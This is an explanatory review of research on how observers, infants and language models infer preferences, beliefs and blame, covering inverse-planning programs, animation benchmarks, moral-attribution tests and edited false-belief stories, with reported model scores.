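Suppose soup is Maya's favourite dish at the canteen. The canteen serves soup and salad on Monday and adds curry on Tuesday, and she takes soup both days. A robot that wrongly treats curry as available on Monday will infer that she prefers soup to curry, which is true, although Monday's lunch gave no evidence for it. A robot that wrongly treats curry as missing on Tuesday will fail to draw the same true conclusion, even though her choice that day supports it. The loss from the second error cancels the gain from the first.

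Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure which options a person had should assume too many rather than too few. Ben, who always thinks both dishes are on the counter, already does this. His conclusion is unjustified but happens to be right when Maya likes soup best, and it is wrong when she would have taken the curry. The advice is based on average performance over randomly generated option sets. A minimal-pair test checks whether the observer's conclusion follows from what he saw, so Ben fails it even when his conclusion is right.

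### Building ignorance and temptation into the inference

An observer who has the right list of dishes still has to allow for what Maya knew about them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's beliefs along with her values and her susceptibility to temptation.

The model represents temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

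Only some people foresee such changes of mind. In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She did not expect the smell of doughnuts to matter. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

An observer who allows only for random error would have to treat both routes as mistakes. The program instead models many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, impatience, foresight and level of random error. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule, as an observer does with Maya's lunch. If Alice lacks foresight, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop.

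Allowing for temptation can reverse the preference that counting choices suggests. In another example, a person eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three and goes to the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she is more likely to have given in to temptation twice than to have gone to the café once by chance.

Suppose Beth's long route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed. If she knows it is closed, her route is not evidence of how much she likes noodles. If she believes it is open, she may have been on her way there, so the route is evidence that she likes noodles a lot. The route is identical in both cases, so this is an ignorance contrast, and the program's conclusion changes in the right way.

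Evans and colleagues checked one part of this against people's judgments. They told 120 people that Alice and Beth each knew the facts and had chosen the café before, then showed them the two routes. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above alternatives such as wanting variety or a long walk.

The program can detect only the failings that its designers included in its model. It models false beliefs and impatience, so it will attribute a choice that results from habit, superstition or a manager's order to one of those failings or to random error. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too. The program can separate what Alice wants from how she chooses only because its designers decided beforehand which ways of choosing are plausible.

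### Animations with matched endings

Researchers have also turned the infant experiments into large tests for machines. In *AGENT*, a set of 8,400 short animations by Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), a simple shape moves around walls, ramps and gaps to reach objects. A viewer first watches how the shape behaves, and then sees one of two endings, one expected and one surprising. There are four scenarios:

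| Scenario | What the viewer sees first | Surprising ending |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The shape goes to one of two objects | It goes to the other object |
| Efficiency | The shape goes round or over an obstacle | The obstacle has gone, but the shape takes the same detour |
| Hidden constraint | The shape makes a detour behind a screen | The screen falls and there was nothing to avoid |
| Cost and reward | The shape crosses a harder obstacle for one object than for the other | It goes to the object for which it made less effort |

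A model scores a point if it rates the surprising ending as more surprising than the matching expected one, so guessing gives 50%. Shu and colleagues also added versions to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In one, the screen falls to reveal a wall with a doorway. A model that has learned only that an empty space is surprising will fail to detect that the detour was still unnecessary.

The human baseline came from 300 people, each of whom saw only one ending of any scene. Ten people rated each of 240 endings. Individuals were right 91% of the time, and ratings averaged across people put every pair in the right order. The researchers then tested two models. BIPaCK combines a physics simulator with a planner and infers what the shape wants by working out which preferences would produce its movements. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns to predict movements from examples.

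| Test | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| All types of scene seen in training | 96% | 90% |
| One type of scene left out of training | 94% | 65% |
| One whole scenario left out of training | 94% | 71% |

The second and third rows show that the neural network doesn't read behaviour as well as a person does, although the first row alone would suggest that it nearly does. The preference scenes show one reason. When the less preferred object was also harder to reach, the network scored 100%, but when both objects were equally easy to reach, it scored 57%. It had learned that shapes avoid difficult obstacles, which gives the right answer in the first case without inferring which object the shape prefers. BIPaCK does better, but it relies on a built-in account of physics and planning. In these tests, both models also received the exact positions of everything in the scene instead of having to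 extract them from the video. Later scores on AGENT are hard to find.

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark* by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) uses plainer animations, in which flat shapes move around a grid seen from above. In one task, the viewer watches a shape go to the same one of two objects eight times. In the final animation, the shape goes to the other object. In one version, barriers now surround its favourite, and in the other, its favourite is still within reach. Only the second version should surprise the viewer.

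Three neural networks scored between 74% and 82% on this contrast. On a simpler task about which object the shape preferred, two of them scored close to chance (50%) and the third scored 26%. The first two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer, while the third had learned to predict that it would go to the same place rather than the same object. A model can therefore do fairly well on a constraint contrast without inferring the preference that the constraint is supposed to block, perhaps because it has learned which paths are open.

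The program in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) then scored 99.7% on both tasks. It infers from the eight earlier animations how strongly the shape prefers each object and how directly it tends to move. Before predicting the shape's next choice, it removes any object that the shape can't reach. Because the designers wrote that step by hand, the score shows that removing unreachable objects is enough to pass the test, but not that a model will learn to do this from examples.

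Human infants did less well than the program. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds and timed how long they looked at each ending. The infants looked longer when the shape changed its preferred object and when it took a needless detour. On the constraint contrast, the 47 infants showed no sign of distinguishing the two endings (p = 0.891). Slightly older infants did allow for what a person could see in Luo and Baillargeon's experiment with screens, so the bare shapes or the view from above may have made this task harder. The "correct" answer to this task comes from the designers' theory and from experiments with other materials. The 99.7% measures agreement with that answer, and the infants' results do not confirm that humans share it.

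### Ignorance and orders in tests of language models

Language models can also do part of the inference in a program like the one by Evans and colleagues. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model estimate how likely a person with a given preference would be to take each action. Their program then combined these estimates using Bayes' rule.

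One test involves a person looking for lunch. She starts where she can see a Chinese restaurant, walks through two more rooms until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, she presumably wanted Japanese food and didn't know the restaurant was closed. If it is open, she saw it and walked away, so she can't have strongly preferred it.

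GPT-4o had to divide 100% of its confidence among 20 possible descriptions of the person's tastes, starting with 5% on each. For the closed restaurant, the intended description was that she likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

| Method | Confidence in that description, restaurant closed | Same description, restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o with the program | 48.4% | 0.3% |

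On its own, GPT-4o barely distinguished the two versions, and its small change was in the wrong direction. Asking it to reason step by step raised the first figure to only 11.9%. The same model supplied the estimates that the program used, so it could judge what someone who loves Japanese food would do at each point, but it had trouble inferring her tastes from the whole walk.

Another scenario is even more like Maya's lunches. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but at three meals out of four she eats something else because of illness or because she has little choice. GPT-4o alone put 62% of its confidence on descriptions in which she likes plain or comforting food, and 5% on ones in which she likes Thai or Indian food. With the program, it put 37% on Thai or Indian. This is a single invented story, so the percentages are only an illustration.

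Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgments for either scenario. They argue that their program probably matches people because its answers about the restaurants were close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and such observers have matched people on similar tasks. They did have human scores for MMToM-QA, a test in which a person searches a flat and the observer has to say what the person is looking for. People scored 86% when the searcher's beliefs were true and 77% when they were false. GPT-4 scored 48% and 43% alone, and 78% and 47% with the program, so the program added 30 points when beliefs were true but only 4 when they were false. The true-belief and false-belief scenes are not minimal pairs, so they may differ in other ways.

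A minimal pair testing the effect of knowledge would keep the walk to the Japanese restaurant identical and change only whether the person already knew it was closed. If she knew, she can't have been going there to eat. Neither Gelpí and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested such a pair, and all the language models they used date from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how current models compare with people on this test.

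Nobody in these experiments on models chooses a candy, a route or a meal because of an order or a threat, so the experiments can't show whether a model would treat an instruction as people do. Jones and Harris's readers discounted essays written to order but didn't ignore them completely. A tester could compare people and current models by adding an instruction, with a stated penalty for disobeying, to some of the 47 candy choices and asking both to rank the whole list again.

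## Experiments on models: blame when knowledge, freedom or control changes

The facts that help an observer work out what Maya likes also matter when people decide whether to blame her. Suppose Maya brings a colleague soup, and the colleague has an allergic reaction. Observers will want to know whether Maya knew about the allergy, whether someone told her to bring that soup, and whether the canteen had anything else. Unlike the experiments on candies and restaurants, experiments on blame include cases where someone is ordered to act, but few of them change one fact at a time.

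### Who is to blame for the artillery strike

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on stories in which someone comes to harm. In one, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. Workers are cleaning inside A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the strike do. The platoon leader orders the soldier to strike A, and the workers are injured.

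The model has to rate how responsible each of the three is and, separately, how much each should be blamed, using "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Responsibility means being accountable for what happened, while blame means deserving moral criticism, so a good excuse can reduce blame without reducing responsibility.

The stories draw on theories of how people explain behaviour, from which Yu and colleagues take five dimensions. The last three columns below apply their definitions to the artillery story:

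| Dimension | Question | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person act deliberately? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Did the person act free of orders, threats and pressure? | Yes | Partly: had to strike, but chose the building | No |
| Foreknowledge | Did the person know that harm could follow, or should they have known? | No, unless a general should have checked | Yes | Yes |
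| Controllability | Could the person have prevented the harm in practice? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Obligation | Did the person have a duty to prevent the harm? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Intention here concerns the act and not the harm. The general meant to order a strike but did not mean to hurt anyone.

The platoon leader has the weakest excuse, because the leader knew about the workers and was free to choose the empty building. The other two are harder to rank, because the general's excuse is ignorance and the soldier's is an order. An observer who cares only about what people knew will blame the soldier more, and one who cares only about freedom will blame the general more.

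A tester could turn this story into an ignorance contrast by having an aide tell the general about the workers. For a coercion contrast, the general could order a strike on building A, so that the platoon leader, like the soldier, would have the excuse of following orders.

Yu and colleagues produced their stories from 11 templates, with settings such as a driving test, a laboratory and a military strike. In some, nobody has authority over anyone else, while in others one person gives orders to another or supervises them, as a parent does a child. Each template fixes some dimensions and varies the rest. For example, only intention and foreknowledge vary in five of the settings without authority. Each story has three people, which allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and each of these five settings has 64 stories.

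Foreknowledge varies in every template, but a person's role always determines whether they act voluntarily, so no two stories show the same soldier acting with and without orders. The researchers also varied names, details and phrasing between stories so that a model could not rely on repeated wording. This was sensible, but it means the stories are not minimal pairs. Yu and colleagues score single answers and rankings, which can show where models and people disagree but not which fact caused the disagreement.

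### How often the models agreed with the experts

The test has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, 4,776 from the templates and the rest from rewritten Reddit posts about real conflicts. Grok 4.3 did best overall, matching the experts' answer exactly 58% of the time. Its ranking of the people in each story had an average correlation of 0.627 with the experts' ranking. For comparison, always giving the most common answer would match the experts on about 41% of the responsibility questions.

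Most of the models ranked people better on blame than on responsibility, but matched the experts' exact level less often on blame. Ranking measures only the order, so a model can do well on it without matching any of the levels. For example, if the experts assign the general no blame, the soldier low blame and the platoon leader medium blame, a model that answers "low", "medium" and "high" ranks all three correctly but rates each one level too high.

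The models disagreed with the experts most about stories involving authority. For the nine models that Yu and colleagues accessed through the developers' services, average rank correlations with the experts' responsibility rankings ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 when nobody had authority over anyone else. They were below 0.34 for stories about supervisors and for stories about orders. Grok 4.3's correlations for the three kinds of story were 0.67, 0.23 and 0.32 on responsibility, and 0.76, 0.48 and 0.65 on blame. A story with two or three people allows only a few possible rankings, so these figures are meaningful only as averages over many stories.

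The gaps between dimensions depended on the model. The table shows how often two models matched the experts exactly on blame, according to whether each dimension was present in the person they were judging:

| Dimension | GPT-5-mini, present | GPT-5-mini, absent | Grok 4.3, present | Grok 4.3, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 54% | 33% | 59% | 62% |
| Voluntariness | 56% | 56% | 63% | 60% |
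| Foreknowledge | 60% | 36% | 61% | 59% |
| Controllability | 55% | 37% | 61% | 58% |
| Obligation | 49% | 44% | 59% | 62% |

GPT-5-mini disagreed with the experts most often when the person had one of the usual excuses: they did not know about the danger, did not act deliberately or could not have prevented the harm. Grok 4.3 agreed with the experts on blame about equally often with or without these excuses, but its agreement on responsibility fell from 63% to 48% when the person lacked foreknowledge and from 62% to 47% when they lacked control.

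The groups differ in more than whether people had an excuse, so the results don't establish that models are bad at judging excuses. People with no excuse may be easier to judge because "high" is so often the right answer for them. The percentages also don't show whether the models were too harsh or too lenient. A tester could find out by giving the general the missing information and comparing the size of the model's shift in judgement with the experts'.

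Listing the five dimensions in the prompt made little difference. Averaged over all models and both kinds of question, exact agreement was 40.5% when models answered directly, 41.9% when they were prompted to consider the five dimensions, and 43.1% when they were prompted only to reason step by step. Agreement rose with size among the 23 open models. Many of the commercial models were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may agree with the experts more often.

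Yu and colleagues also examined the internal states of five small open models. They could detect all five dimensions in those states better than chance, most reliably intention and obligation. When they pushed the states towards or away from these two dimensions, the models' judgments shifted as theory predicts. Results for the other three were less consistent.

### Two experts as the human reference

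For the human reference, two specialists in social psychology independently answered 8,800 questions and agreed on 86.8%. Yu and colleagues dropped the 1,161 questions on which the specialists disagreed, which probably made the test easier for the models. The specialists agreed less often on stories about supervisors and on the Reddit posts than on stories without authority, so dropping these questions removed more of the cases in which blame is hard to assign.

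The experts also had written guidelines for considering whether the person acted knowingly and voluntarily. Under these guidelines, someone who lacked foreknowledge may deserve less blame. The reference is therefore closer to how trained judges apply a theory of blame than to how people in general assign it. The difference matters because ordinary people paid much less attention to ignorance in a separate experiment about patients who need a kidney.

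### Earlier attempts to measure each factor

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already tried to measure how much each fact moves a judgment. For *MoCa*, they collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The question was whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 of the stories, and whether a harmful choice was morally permissible in the other 62. They gathered 25 yes-or-no answers to each story, and experts recorded which factors it contained.

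In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. Both children's weight was necessary, but because Billy broke a rule, people tend to say he caused it.

Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of a factor by taking the average share of "yes" answers in stories with that factor and subtracting the average share in stories with its opposite. For example, if people called a harmful act permissible in 60% of answers when the harm would have happened anyway, and in 45% when it was avoidable, the effect would be 15 points. The same calculation on a model's answers gives a figure to compare with the human one.

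GPT-4 had the highest overall agreement with people, at 43.1% on causes and 41.9% on permissibility, with "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" as the possible outcomes. The effects of single factors revealed differences that these totals hid:

- **Unusual events.** People were about 25 points more likely to call an event the cause if it was abnormal. One version of GPT-3.5 reacted more strongly than people did, and several smaller models did not react in this way at all.
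- **Personal force.** People were less willing to permit harm that involved physical force, such as a push. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency.
- **Means or side effect.** People were more willing to permit harm that was a side effect of doing good than harm that was necessary to achieve it. No model showed a clear preference.

However, the method compares averages over different stories. If the stories about avoidable harm happened to involve more deaths, the estimated effect of avoidability would include part of the effect of the deaths. With only 62 stories about permissibility, such coincidences are likely.

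Matched stories avoid this problem. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used GPT-4 to fill in templates that produced eight versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. The versions combine three changes:

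- The loss of the park is either necessary for the improvements or a side effect of them.
- The loss either depends on Noor's decision or will happen anyway because the city has ordered construction.
- Noor either renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

The full collection has 50 dilemmas and 400 versions. Fränken and colleagues tested 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten of the dilemmas. Both the people and the models rated the choice as less permissible, and the harm as more intentional, when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means to the goal.

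The effects on people were small, however. The estimated effect on permissibility was 0.24 for avoidability and 0.09 for means versus side effect. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people did not judge actions more harshly than failures to act. If anything, they found actions slightly more permissible.

Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have added details. A reader might assume that another architect would renovate the park if Noor refused, which would make the "avoidable" harm unavoidable too. Failing to stop a colleague may also feel different from letting a runaway trolley roll on, the usual example of an omission.

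GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects here but had shown no clear preference in the stories that Nie and colleagues collected. Matching the stories may have exposed an effect that other differences between them had hidden, although the wording and the version of GPT-4 may also explain the change. When GPT-4 had to write a means and a side effect at once, it often failed to keep them apart, so the researchers generated them separately. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date, so their lasting value is in their methods.

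### Patients who stopped, and patients who did not know

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested more recent models on edited versions of one story. Two patients need the same kidney. They are alike except that patient B has smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly, any of which can damage the kidneys. Patient B stops after the diagnosis in one version and continues in the other. The researchers ran 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. They compared the answers with those Chan and colleagues collected from people in 2024.

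On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour 4.42 on average, and models rated it 4.43. Models gave slightly lower average ratings than people for B's responsibility for the illness (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing out on the transplant (3.37 against 3.56). The models that reasoned at length were close to people on all three questions.

The models also responded to the edit much as people did. The table shows how far the average rating fell when patient B had stopped:

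| Patient B's responsibility for | Fall in human rating | Fall in model rating | Model shift ÷ human shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| The illness | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Not getting the kidney | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

Stopping does not undo the earlier smoking, so it hardly affects responsibility for that smoking. But it clearly affects whether patient B is responsible for missing out on the kidney. A tester therefore has to classify an edit together with the question that follows it, since this edit is nearly neutral for the first question and decisive for the second.

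In every story of a second set, patient B had stopped the harmful habit and had the same prospects as patient A, who had never had it. People chose patient A for the kidney in 67.6% of their answers, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of theirs. The models also gave higher agreement ratings to the view that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

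The models were also much less likely than people to say that it was patient B's own fault if the kidney went to patient A. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models accept the word "responsible" more readily than the harsher "fault". Part of the difference may come from the story, because the fault question appeared only in versions where patient B had stopped and was unlikely to relapse.

Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of models that rated patient B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In most cases, the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Many people would defend that principle, and nearly a third of the human participants also preferred to decide at random. But someone who tested only how models rate responsibility would conclude that they think about these patients as people do,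 and would wrongly predict who they think should get the kidney.

The second set of stories also varied what the patients knew, in three versions:

- They knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure.
- They did not know, but could easily have found out, and most people around them knew.
- They did not know and could not easily have found out, and most people around them did not know either.

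People's ratings hardly changed between versions. The models gave similar ratings in the first two versions but rated responsibility and fault much lower in the third. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to patient A in 37.4% of answers when the patients knew the risk, but in only 12.6% when they had no easy way to find out. Being wrongly told by a person or an AI that the behaviour was safe had about the same effect as having no access to the facts.

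The third version changes several facts at once, so it doesn't show which one affected the models' answers. The second is more precise, and the answers changed little in response to it, which suggests that they depend less on whether a patient knew than on whether the patient could have known. That fits the definition of foreknowledge used by Yu and colleagues, which includes what a person should have foreseen.

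The two studies use different standards for the same kind of edit. Ignorance reduced blame under the guidelines given to the two experts, but Chan and colleagues' participants gave it little weight. A model that excuses an ignorant smoker could therefore move closer to the experts and further from the public. Participants may have found it hard to believe that a smoker could know nothing of the risks. If so, their judgments might shift more with a less familiar danger. Until someone tests this, treating the models' response to ignorance as a general error would be unwise.

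### The fundamental attribution error in models

The transplant stories contain no orders or threats, so they can't show whether models attribute behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one, the fundamental attribution error. Each test has two versions, a control and a treatment that should bring out the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details using 200 situations that a manager might face.

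The score runs from −1 to 1. It is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, with a sign for direction. A model that answers 5 to one version and 4 to the other would score 0.2. GPT-4o averaged 0.18 on the fundamental attribution error, which suggests a mild tendency toward the human bias.

The design compares each model with itself, not with people. Jones and Harris found a large gap between the attitudes that readers inferred from essays written to order, but there is no comparable human figure for these stories about managers. GPT-4o, which scored 0.18, could therefore make the error more than people do, less or to the same degree.

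Each test also lacks a neutral change, so part of the score may reflect the model's reaction to the wording. The average can hide large errors, because a model that gives too much weight to character in half the stories and too much to circumstances in the other half will score about zero.

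## Hand-edited false-belief stories

The stories about blame told the model what each person knew. In a false-belief story, a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, and the reader has to work out what the character knows. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be mistaken. A small edit can correct the character's mistake, so the original and the edited story form an ignorance contrast. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about what to conclude when a model reads the original as people do but gives the same answer after the edit.

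### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. She reads the label. A reader who knows about the popcorn has to set that knowledge aside to say that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave models 40 false-belief stories. Some were about misleading labels. In others, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as when John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. A version of GPT-3 from 2020 solved about 40% of the stories, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-3.5 did better. In a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", it almost always completed a sentence about what she would see in the bag with "popcorn"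 and one about what she believed was in it with "chocolate".

Kosinski suggested that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe, might have emerged in models as a by-product of learning to predict text. The results seemed to mean either that the stories measure theory of mind and the models have it, or that psychologists need to rethink what the stories measure in children.

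### Eight edits that should change the answer

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, edited the stories about the bag and the cat so that the old answer no longer made sense. GPT-3.5 kept giving it:

| Edit | Sensible answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | No way to tell | 98% |
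| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | In the box | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | On the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | In the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99% |

Some of the edits are more convincing than others. If Sam can't read or see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains either chocolate or popcorn. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", so it could not easily answer that she had no way to tell. A person made to complete it might also write "chocolate".

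GPT-3.5's answer also depended on how Ullman asked about the belief. When the transparent-bag story ended with Sam delighted by her find and the model had to say what she loves eating, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite result. Ullman attributed the difference to an accidental double space in the story.

### How much one failure should count

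Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but can't work out 213 × 261. It scores over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised products instead of learning to multiply. Similarly, the rule "people believe what labels say" gives the right answer to every story like the original one about Sam, so only an edited story can show that a model relies on this rule.

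Ullman also argues that researchers can keep using the tests without crediting models that pass them with theory of mind. People judge whether someone has a mind from more than their answers, so a test can be informative about children but prove little about a machine that passes it. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly want researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as animal researchers try to do.

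In a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski fairly points out that Ullman edited only two of the 40 stories. Kosinski also rebuilt the test after criticism. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each false-belief story comes with three closely matched stories in which the character is not mistaken. Sam might open the bag and look inside, the label might be correct, or a cousin might tell her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label.

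To solve a task, a model had to answer two questions about each of these eight stories and get all 16 answers right. The model that Ullman had tested solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again about as many as six-year-olds. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 98% of individual answers right to solve 75% of the tasks, and a model that got 90% right would solve only about 20%. GPT-4's result is therefore hard to explain by a rule as simple as "people believe what labels say".

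People also make mistakes on edited stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that both people and models answered ordinary false-belief stories almost perfectly. The researchers then gave 757 people edits like Ullman's, and the people failed on half of the edits. GPT models also did poorly, as Ullman had found.

People have theory of mind and still get some edited stories wrong, so failing one doesn't prove that a model lacks it. But Hu and colleagues note that the models did worse than people, so human error doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

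### Which step the model misses

A reader needs several steps to get from "the bag is transparent" to "Sam believes it contains popcorn". In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) stated these steps in the story, one at a time, to try to find out which step models miss.

In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time. Pi and colleagues collected 20 answers to each version of each story:

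| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

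Both models did much worse than guessing on the first version, so they were biased towards the label. Explaining what "transparent" means did not help. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents brought GPT-4 close to the score Kosinski had reported for unedited stories.

The last version is longer than the first and mentions Anna's mental state, and either difference might have helped. To check this, Pi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two more versions. It was right 27% of the time when Anna recognised what the label said, and 56% of the time when she visualised what was inside. Extra length and mental-state words therefore explain only part of the improvement.

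GPT-4 seems to have missed the step from seeing something to knowing what it is. This partly defends GPT-4, because it could use Anna's knowledge once the story stated it, even though the wording was no closer to the original stories than Ullman's edits were. But Pi and colleagues consider the step from seeing to knowing part of theory of mind, and the version GPT-4 got right nearly gives away the answer.

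Kosinski's results for the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 fit this explanation. When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, GPT-4 said 88.5% of the time that she would tell a friend about a bag of popcorn. Opening a bag and looking inside is a more explicit way to learn its contents than reading the label on a transparent bag.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This can't be the whole explanation, because telling GPT-4 that people can see through the container didn't help.

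### New stories for newer models

Newer models may have seen Ullman's stories in their training data. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of the eight edits and reported scores for seven. They tested four models that reason in writing before they answer, and also tested one of them, Claude, with this reasoning turned off.

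An answer earned full marks if both it and the explanation were right, and half marks if it was nearly right or if the model corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the average score on the two questions about each story:

| What the story changes | Claude, with reasoning | Claude, without | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container is transparent | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
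| Character can't read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object is on top, not inside | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each edit has only one story, so a single odd sentence can change a whole row of results. Some of the lost marks may also come from unclear questions. In one story, Jake believes a friend who says that a shoe box contains toys. The question then states that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box, and asks whether this is true or false. DeepSeek R1 alternated between treating his delight as a fact in the story and treating it as the claim to judge.

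Even so, the models solved most of the edits that GPT-3.5 had failed. The two they did worst on both depend on the returning character seeing where the object is.

### The flower on the suitcase

In the story that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room. The questions for the model are where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

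The intended answer to both questions is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view on top of it and Adu should see it when he comes in. If Lin had instead moved the flower from inside the chest to inside the suitcase, Adu would have had no way of knowing. In all five settings, the answers implied that Adu wouldn't see the flower on top of the suitcase.

The story gives readers several reasons to choose the chest:

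- It doesn't say that Adu looks around or sees the flower. Ullman's story about the cat did say that John looks around the room, but the new one leaves this out.
- It says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. This could be true even after he sees the flower, because he still wouldn't know who moved it. But a reader could take it to mean that he doesn't know it has moved.
- One question asks where Adu "will look for" the flower. People don't usually look for something they can already see, so the question suggests that he hasn't noticed it.

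The question could also refer to either of two moments. As Adu opens the door, he presumably still thinks the flower is on the chest. A moment later, he sees it on the suitcase.

De Haan and colleagues report no human answers to this story, so the zeros show that the models missed the intended answer, but not that they disagreed with people. If 70% of people also chose the chest, the models would be giving the majority reading, whereas if 90% chose the suitcase, they would be making a clear mistake. Strachan and colleagues' results make the first possibility realistic enough that a tester should check how people answer.

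A tester could show people and models four versions of the story, with the flower inside the containers, on top of them, on top with Adu looking around, or on top with Adu seeing it on the suitcase. If most people changed their answer to the suitcase in the second version and the models did so only in the fourth, the models would be missing something that people infer. If people also needed to read that Adu looked around, the original story would be at fault.

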